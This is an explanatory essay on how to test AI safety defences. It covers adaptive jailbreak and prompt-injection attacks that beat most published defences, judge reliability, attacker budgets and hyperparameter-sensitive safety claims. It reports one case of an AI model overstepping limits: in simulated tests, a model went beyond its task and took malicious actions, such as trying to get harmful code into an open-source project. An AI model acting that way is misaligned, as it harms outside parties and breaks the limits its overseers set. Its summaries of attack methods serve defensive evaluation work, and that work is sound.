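Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one that uses it.
- Random changes fool the classifier where the gradient attack fails.
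- Allowing much larger changes to the image doesn't make the attack more successful.

An attack with more freedom or information should do at least as well as one with less. If it does worse, its search has probably got stuck, and its low success rate is not evidence that the defence is robust.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then explained how to carry out an adaptive attack, one designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. Earlier papers had mostly reported that a defence failed, without explaining how to find the failure.

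### Language model defences under adaptive attack

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user phrases a request to get around the model's refusals. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers testing language models had forgotten the lessons from image classifiers. Most tested their defences on fixed collections of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences, choosing the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. Some attacks followed gradients, some used reinforcement learning, and others repeatedly varied the most promising prompts. More than 500 people also took part in a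 competition to defeat the defences by hand.

The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero. Under adaptive attacks, most of the rates exceeded 90%. Against one defence that fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. A detector called PIGuard did somewhat better, at 71%. For MELON, which looks for injections by running the model a second time with a different task, the rate was 76% when the attacker had no information about the defence and 95% when they did. Testers therefore have to report what the attacker knew, along with the other settings.

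The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge can't explain these results. But they used different tests for different defences, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures.

Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. Counting a success by any participant favours the humans, but the comparison shows that a defence may still be insecure when an automated attack fails.

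Google found a similar gap in its own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0. A large set of the old attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then tuned new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often each made the model leak a passport number through an email or calendar tool.

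| How the attack searches | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Another model explores many rewordings | 53.6% | 94.6% |
| Another model revises its attempts using criticism | 40.8% | 59.6% |
| Random text added to the instruction | 4.2% | 0% |

A tester with only the third attack would have reported almost complete protection. The training did help, since the first attack had succeeded 99.8% of the time on the email task against Gemini 2.0. The calendar task used a tool that did not appear in the training data. On that task, the first attack had succeeded every time and still succeeded almost as often after the training, while the success rates of the other two fell from 96.8% and 98.6%. The 18% figure isn't directly comparable with the table because it comes from a different mix of tools.

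Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than attacks tuned without the defence. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the attack succeeded more often when tuned on the undefended model than when tuned against the defence. They suspect that some defences gave the attack's search poor feedback, much as hidden gradients do in attacks on image classifiers. A tester should therefore run both versions and report the higher success rate.

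*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller average gap between fixed and adaptive tests. It compares the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The fixed tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

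### Choosing a defence or its settings with a fixed test

A fixed test can lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared two ways of changing the prompt to protect a Llama model. One adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations, and the other, called spotlighting, marks part of the prompt as data that the model shouldn't treat as instructions.

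| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% |

The fixed attacks gave no basis for choosing between them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods, ACT and BCT. On one model, BCT did better against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. On another model, BCT reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Some hyperparameters avoided this loss but weakened the protection against adaptive attacks. A developer who measured only usefulness and resistance to fixed attacks could therefore wrongly include those settings in the usable range.

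A fixed attack may also be too weak to test anything. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have shown an attack success rate near zero. Testers should first confirm that the attack works without the defence, then tune it again with the defence in place, as Hossain and colleagues did for defences against fine-tuning.

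### Repeating the attack

Most automated attacks make random choices, so their results vary between seeds. Suppose an attack defeats a defence with 30% of seeds. A tester who runs it once will report the defence safe 70% of the time. The chance that five independent runs all fail is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so even five runs would miss the weakness about 17% of the time. Nine would bring this chance down to 4%.

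Most jailbreak papers use a single seed, according to *The Great Pretender* (2026), but results can vary widely between seeds. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran one automated search for weaknesses with five seeds. One seed produced 16 findings, but the average was 4.6.

An attack can also succeed on different requests from run to run while its overall success rate stays fairly steady. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against an undefended model. It succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlation between the results of two runs averaged 0.62. Two runs therefore disagreed on roughly 15% of requests, and at least one of the two succeeded on about 81%.

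The runs have to be independent. In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same random choices for different defences. If a defence didn't interfere with the search, the attack repeated itself, so five such runs would give no more information than one.

### When to report the mean and when the worst run

Suppose five runs of an attack have success rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 46%. The mean is 12% and the highest is 46%. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can retry and recognise a success.

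Someone who has downloaded a model can run an attack with many seeds and keep the best result, so the relevant run is the one where the defence does worst. The five-seed retest of TAR showed how much this can matter. The mean is better for estimating the total harm from many people who each run the attack once, or for comparing the typical performance of two attacks.

Prompt injection can require a combination of the two. An attacker can test many hidden instructions privately and send the best one to thousands of people, but may get only one attempt at each person. The relevant number is then that instruction's average success rate across new victims. Shi and colleagues measured something close to this by testing each instruction on conversations not used in the search.

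Reporting the worst of many results introduces selection bias, just as reporting the best result of a hyperparameter sweep does, but here the bias makes the defence look less safe than it is. Shi and colleagues chose the best of fewer than 20 instructions using the same test conversations they used to report its success rate. With 500 conversations, this would add at most about four percentage points to the reported rate.

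The worst result tends to get worse with more runs, so it means little unless the tester reports how many there were. A good report gives the result of every run.

### Small prompt sets

The number of test requests limits how precisely defences can be compared. If two defences are each tested on a separate set of 150 requests and both have success rates near 50%, the difference has to exceed about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 40 requests each, it has to exceed about 22. Using the same requests for both defences usually makes the comparison more precise, but many papers compare their results with figures from other studies.

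Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets make research faster and cheaper, and are adequate when an effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a set, its true success rate is at least 94%, with 95% confidence, which is more than enough to disprove a claim of robustness. But if it fails on all 50, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%.

RETA, the defence proposed by He, Wang and colleagues, illustrates this limit. It kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, much better than the older defences. With 40 cases, no attack succeeded more than three times, but three successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate as high as 18%.

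### Unreliable judges

The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of defence. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. It measured precision, the share of answers marked harmful that really were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge caught. The reported success rate is

true rate × recall / precision

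A specialised classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If these figures held in a test where 40% of answers were harmful, the classifier would flag about 47% of all answers as harmful, while the chat models would flag from about 3% to about 30%.

Judges can also be biased towards particular attacks or models. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the attack success rates measured with each differed by up to 25% for some attacks. Using the same judge for every defence doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a defence can change the model's style in a way that causes that judge to score answers wrongly.

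False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and the errors are independent, an attack with 50 attempts per request will appear to succeed on about 40% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them harmful.

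That paper also reports that other judges performed only slightly better than chance. Those judges were assessing answers that had already triggered one judge. Such answers are harder to assess than plain refusals, so the result probably understates how well judges do in an ordinary test. The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed.

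A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. This happened with 240 of 8,003 answers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, mostly where the attack had worked. Counting these cases as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences. The researchers had a second judge and a person review them.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. They also recommend judging the complete answer, because studies cut answers off at different lengths, which changes the success rate.

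### Stating the attacker's budget

One objection to adaptive testing is that an attacker with unlimited time and computing power can defeat almost anything, so a defence that fails may still work against realistic threats. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and say they aimed to find out whether the defences worked, not how hard they were to defeat. He, Wen and colleagues point out that companies limit how many requests a customer can send and may suspend accounts that repeatedly try to get harmful answers, so unlimited access to a hosted model is unrealistic.

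This objection is weaker when attacks are cheap. Shi and colleagues built a highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 for less than $10 of computing. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a group of ordinary graphics processors.

The better reply is to include the attacker's budget in the safety claim. He, Wen and colleagues define the success rate at a budget of B as the share of requests for which at least one of the first B answers is harmful. They recommend reporting this rate for every budget up to the maximum, because the most dangerous attack can change. Against a small Llama model, two attacks had these success rates:

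| Attack | 5 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another model refines the prompt | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Random variations of the prompt | 43.5% | 96.0% |

A company that blocks users after five suspicious requests should worry more about the first attack, unless attackers can open new accounts. If the weights are public, the limit doesn't restrict them.

Besides the number of answers, the budget includes the attacker's computing power, the time of skilled people, and knowledge of the defence. A bigger search isn't always a stronger test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a separate model that screens for harmful content cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard. A claim therefore has to include the types of attack and the effort spent on each.

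*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping them, and the limit on answers. It also recommends a baseline with the same number of attempts as the attack. If an attack gets five answers per request, the tester should also send the unchanged request five times, since some successes may come from repetition alone.

A developer might then claim that an attacker who knows the defence but can't see the weights can get harmful answers to no more than 5% of requests, using any of three named attacks and getting up to 100 answers per request. Other people can test this claim, and customers can decide whether they face stronger attackers.

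Adaptive tests with a stated budget can also show that some systems are much harder to attack than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Claude Fable 5. However, much of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from declining to engage, and the rate rose to 8.19% in the next point release. Developers therefore have to repeat the test for each version.

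Even a low attack success rate may be too high for some uses. Shi and colleagues combined Gemini 2.5's training with a warning against revealing private information. This reduced the success rate of their strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. If 10,000 assistants read the same malicious invitation and had no other protection, about 620 would leak the information.

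## Deciding how much assurance a carefully tuned result gives

A model may well be safe even if its good safety score holds only within a narrow range of hyperparameters. How much people other than the developer should rely on that score depends on what could move the model out of that range and whether anyone would notice in time.

### The case against relying on narrow tuning

A developer whose safety method works only within a narrow range of hyperparameters has to search for good settings again for each new model. The best penalty weight in constrained reinforcement learning changed from task to task, and a step size that worked with one adversarial training schedule destroyed all robustness with another.

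Seemingly minor changes can also take a system out of the range where a safety property holds. RepNoise, for instance, seemed to resist certain fine-tuning attacks until testers shuffled the training examples.

A narrow range also makes luck harder to rule out. If a setting's neighbours also pass, they are extra evidence that its result is real. If only one setting in 40 passes, the developer may have found a very narrow safe range or just got a lucky score.

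Control engineering has an example of excellent performance with almost no margin for error. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is the mathematically optimal way to steer a system that follows linear equations with random noise. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes (2010), such a controller might work very well when the system responds exactly as strongly as the designer assumed, but be unstable if the response is 10% weaker or stronger.

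A proof from 1978 shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin at all. It uses a simple system in which m is the actual strength of the response divided by the assumed strength. The number d grows with the noise driving the system, and f grows with the weight the designer puts on accuracy. The system can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

When d and f are both 10, the system is stable only if m is between 0.92 and 1.01, so a response slightly more than 1% too strong makes it unstable. When both are 34, the upper limit is about 1.0009. The controller is optimal in both cases, so its performance at the assumed strength doesn't show how large the margin is, and designers have to measure it for each design. Similarly, a safety score at a single combination of hyperparameters doesn't show how far they can change before the safety property fails, so that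 range has to be measured too.

### The case for testing the finished model

Defenders of tuned methods can answer that companies deploy a fixed set of weights, and testers can measure that model directly, however sensitive its training was to hyperparameters. If the final test played no part in choosing the model, its margin of error doesn't depend on how many training runs the developer needed. Copies of the weights are identical, so the result also applies to every copy that runs with the same deployment settings.

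Other industries make reliable products with tight tolerances. ICH, an international body that sets common technical requirements for medicines, defines a "design space" in *Pharmaceutical Development Q8(R2)* (2009) as the combinations of material properties and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to assure quality. The manufacturer proposes the space and a regulator approves it. Moving within it doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it normally requires a new regulatory process. A tablet that would fail at a slightly different drying temperature can still be reliable if the factory holds the temperature steady.

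The guideline supports only part of this defence, however. ICH also holds that "quality cannot be tested into products" and that manufacturers have to build it in by design. Manufacturers should describe which settings they considered and highlight those they never varied. Acceptable ranges found by changing one setting at a time do not establish a design space, because settings can interact. A developer who has found one working combination by trial and error has much less evidence than those ranges provide.

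In a later set of questions and answers, ICH also allows manufacturers to replace traditional validation with continuous process verification, which means monitoring and evaluating the process throughout production. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to test every trained model before release and keep monitoring it in use.

### What tests of a finished model can miss

Any test lets some unsafe models through, and this matters more when the recipe produces many of them. The table shows what share of passing models would be unsafe if a test passes 99% of safe models.

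| | Reliable recipe | Narrow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that produce a safe model | 95% | 20% |
| Unsafe share, if the test passes 5% of unsafe models | 0.3% | 17% |
| Unsafe share, if the test passes 0.1% of unsafe models | 0.005% | 0.4% |

A good enough test can therefore make up for an unreliable recipe. But adding more requests of the same kind to the test only reduces errors due to chance. If the test passes 5% of unsafe models because it leaves out the situations in which they fail, a larger sample won't lower that rate.

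OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of GPT-6 Astra that show how much the choice of situation matters. In one, OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult hacking puzzles and planted a weakness in a nearby system that was not part of the task. Attacking that system would have revealed a solution. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts.

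The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task and took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

Rewording the task thus reduced the failure rate thirtyfold, with no change to the model. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated affected these results. Even so, someone who saw only the test with no attacks would have been too confident in the model. OpenAI similarly warns that its zero result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

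The defence also assumes that the model stays fixed, which may not be true if customers can fine-tune it or download its weights.

### A guarantee that does not depend on training settings

For some safety properties, a mathematical guarantee can replace assumptions about training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove such a guarantee for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

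Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, with p above one half. No change to the image of length less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

Suppose 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label. With 95% confidence, the probability p that a noisy copy gets that label is at least 0.997, and at a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.5 the guarantee covers changes to the image up to a length of about 1.37. If p were only 0.6, it would cover changes up to about 0.13.

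The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so the guarantee holds whether the developer tuned the training well or badly. The noise level σ still needs tuning, as the results on ImageNet show:

| Length of change covered | Best σ | Correct with a guarantee | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

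A poor choice of σ makes the system less useful or the guarantees weaker, but it doesn't make the guarantees false. The only remaining statistical risk is an error in estimating p, which has a small probability that the tester chooses in advance.

The guarantee also covers only one image at a time, and only changes up to the stated length. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so it can hold just as strongly for a wrong label. Guaranteeing that a language model will refuse a harmful request is much harder, because no simple measure of distance covers every way to reword the request.

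### Whether safe settings carry over to new models

If safe settings carried over reliably, a developer would only have to find a narrow range once. Drug manufacturers face the same problem when they move from a pilot plant to full production. ICH asks them to justify using a design space developed at a smaller scale. If the design space is meant to cover several scales, they should describe it with quantities that don't depend on scale. For a shear-sensitive mixture, for example, they could specify the shear rate instead of the stirring speed.

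Researchers have found something similar for the first stage of language model training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) describes ways to rescale settings so that values found on a small model still work on a wider or deeper one, though the best settings needed adjustment for longer training. *μpscaling small models* (2026) also reports that the best settings generally carried over between models of different widths. Both papers evaluated settings by prediction error, which doesn't measure safety.

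Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found much less reliable carry-over in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, their study of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, at the same nine combinations of learning rate and β. In DPO, β balances learning the preferences against staying close to the starting model.

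The nine combinations ranked similarly on the two smallest models, and similarly on the three largest, but the rankings tended to reverse between the two groups. The combination chosen for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine for the 4-billion-parameter model. Rankings also changed with the training data, and for the two largest models, the best combination on one dataset was the worst on another.

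These results come from one training seed per combination and measure answer quality and general abilities, not harm. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. This suggests that a developer could save compute when retuning by dropping the weakest settings at that point. This shortcut needs more caution for safety properties, because failures such as catastrophic overfitting can appear suddenly late in training.

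*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured harm directly. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with the same set-up, using both standard DPO and a version that divides training into stages. With the staged version, 2% to 8% of answers to unfamiliar kinds of request were harmful at each size. The rate with standard DPO was 1.6 percentage points higher at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points higher at 4 billion and 29 points higher at 8 billion. Standard DPO might have done better with new settings for each size, but that would also mean its original settings didn't carry over. This experiment, too, used a single seed.

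Comparisons of finished models give conflicting results on whether size itself makes models safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that larger models tend to be more vulnerable to attacks in most open-source families. *aiXamine* (2026) found that, in families whose members received the same later training, safety rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that most studies of this kind compare only two to five sizes or mix different families, and that they define safety differently.

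Models from the same generation can also differ widely in safety, even when their training is similar. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On one set of jailbreaks seeking high-risk biological information, Astra refused 97.3%, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. On cybersecurity jailbreaks, Luna did better than Sol (87.5% compared with 79.8%). Without the hyperparameters, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they contributed to these differences.

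None of these studies varied a safety setting across several model sizes while also measuring harm at every value and repeating the runs with different seeds. None tracked a safe range from one generation of models to the next, either. Until someone publishes such a study, a developer should assume that a narrow safe range will shift between models, and should test each new model.

### What developers disclose about tuning

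Two major system cards from September 2026 give outsiders little evidence about whether a model's properties depend on a narrow range of training settings. OpenAI's section on GPT-6 Astra's data and training describes reinforcement learning in general terms and names no hyperparameters, sweeps or seeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the sources of the training data and the aims of later training, but its training section gives no settings or seeds. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, deeplearning.ai's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

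OpenAI identifies two alignment tests that it built after Astra's training ended. In its fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Anthropic states that its results come from the final versions of the models unless it says otherwise. These details help readers judge whether the tests were independent of training, but they don't show how many candidate models each company tested or how many failed.

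Two cards are too few to show what the whole industry does. They also don't show how developers treat tuning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their recipes secret, but they could disclose the most useful facts without revealing any settings:

- how many full training runs they made, and how many produced an acceptable model
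- how many versions they compared on safety tests
- whether any of those comparisons used the final test
- which deployment and fine-tuning settings they tested, and where the model failed

A company could also give a regulator or auditor the full record in confidence, much as drug manufacturers describe their design space in a regulatory application.

### Five questions to ask about a safety claim

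| Question | What to do if the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|
| Does the developer control the setting? | Judge the claim by the worst result that other people could plausibly reach |
| Is the setting far enough from the edge? | Reject the claim if ordinary variation could cross the edge |
| Would someone detect a move out of the range before it caused harm? | Require a wider margin |
| Did the developer find the range without using the final test? | Disregard the score and test again with new material |
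| Did the range recur on a new model? | Limit the claim to the model that was tested |

The first question is who controls the hyperparameter, because the answer determines how much the other questions matter. A narrow safe range threatens a finished model if customers can still change the setting, as with a fine-tuning learning rate, but not if the setting was fixed during training, as with a training penalty. If attackers control the setting, the safety claim also has to include a limit on the attackers' effort.

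How much assurance a safety margin gives depends on how far the setting is likely to move. Suppose refusals survive fine-tuning at learning rates up to 10⁻⁵. A fine-tuning service that fixes the rate at 3 × 10⁻⁶ has a comfortable margin, but the same model is unsafe for customers whose software uses 2 × 10⁻⁵ by default. ICH doesn't require manufacturers to locate the edge of failure, which makes sense when they can keep the process inside the approved space, but a developer who can't control the setting needs to know where the edge is.

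A small number of test requests can detect a large failure. Suppose a model normally gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, and a faulty software update would raise this to 20%. If the company sends 50 test requests after each update and investigates when at least four answers are harmful, it has a 99% chance of catching the fault and only about a 0.2% chance of a false alarm. This works only if the company runs the test before customers use the update and can still reverse it, so it doesn't help once a model's weights are public.

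### Applying the questions to two claims

Suppose a company runs an assistant for bank customers on its own servers and claims that the assistant gives harmful answers to at most 2% of harmful requests, with one attempt at each. Refusal training worked at only one of nine penalty weights, and even there only 4 of 10 seeds produced an acceptable model. The company chose one of the four with a tuning set, froze the model and ran the final test once. The model gave harmful answers to 24 of 2,000 new requests.

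A different developer publishes a model's weights and claims that people can safely fine-tune it on harmless data. The developer trained 60 versions, tested them all on the same 500 requests and released the best, which gave one harmful answer. It then fine-tuned that version once, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and the score hardly changed. When an outside tester fine-tuned the model at three times that learning rate, it gave harmful answers to 35% of requests.

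| | Bank assistant | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harmful answers | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Who controls the settings | The company | Anyone |
| Distance from the edge | Temperature locked at 0.7; safe in tests up to 1.2 | Fails at three times the tested learning rate |
| Detection | Test requests before every update goes live | None |
| Final test kept separate | Yes | No |
| Range recurred on a new model | No | Not tested |

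The safety claim for the bank assistant is acceptable despite the narrow training recipe. The 95% upper limit on the assistant's rate of harmful answers is about 1.7%, below the company's limit. The penalty weight is now fixed, and the company controls the settings that can still change. Most of the training runs failed, so the company depends heavily on the final test. It should therefore also have outsiders look for kinds of failure that the test leaves out. The claim doesn't cover the company's next model, which will need its own search and final test.

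The claim about the published model is unacceptable even though the model's reported rate is six times lower. If all 60 versions had a true rate of 1% and their errors were independent, there would be a 91% chance that at least one would score 0.2% or better. A new test could correct that problem, but it wouldn't make fine-tuning safe. Users can easily choose the higher learning rate, which failed, and the developer wouldn't know when they did. After a new test, the developer could make a claim about the model as released and publish the fine-tuning results with a warning about that learning rate.
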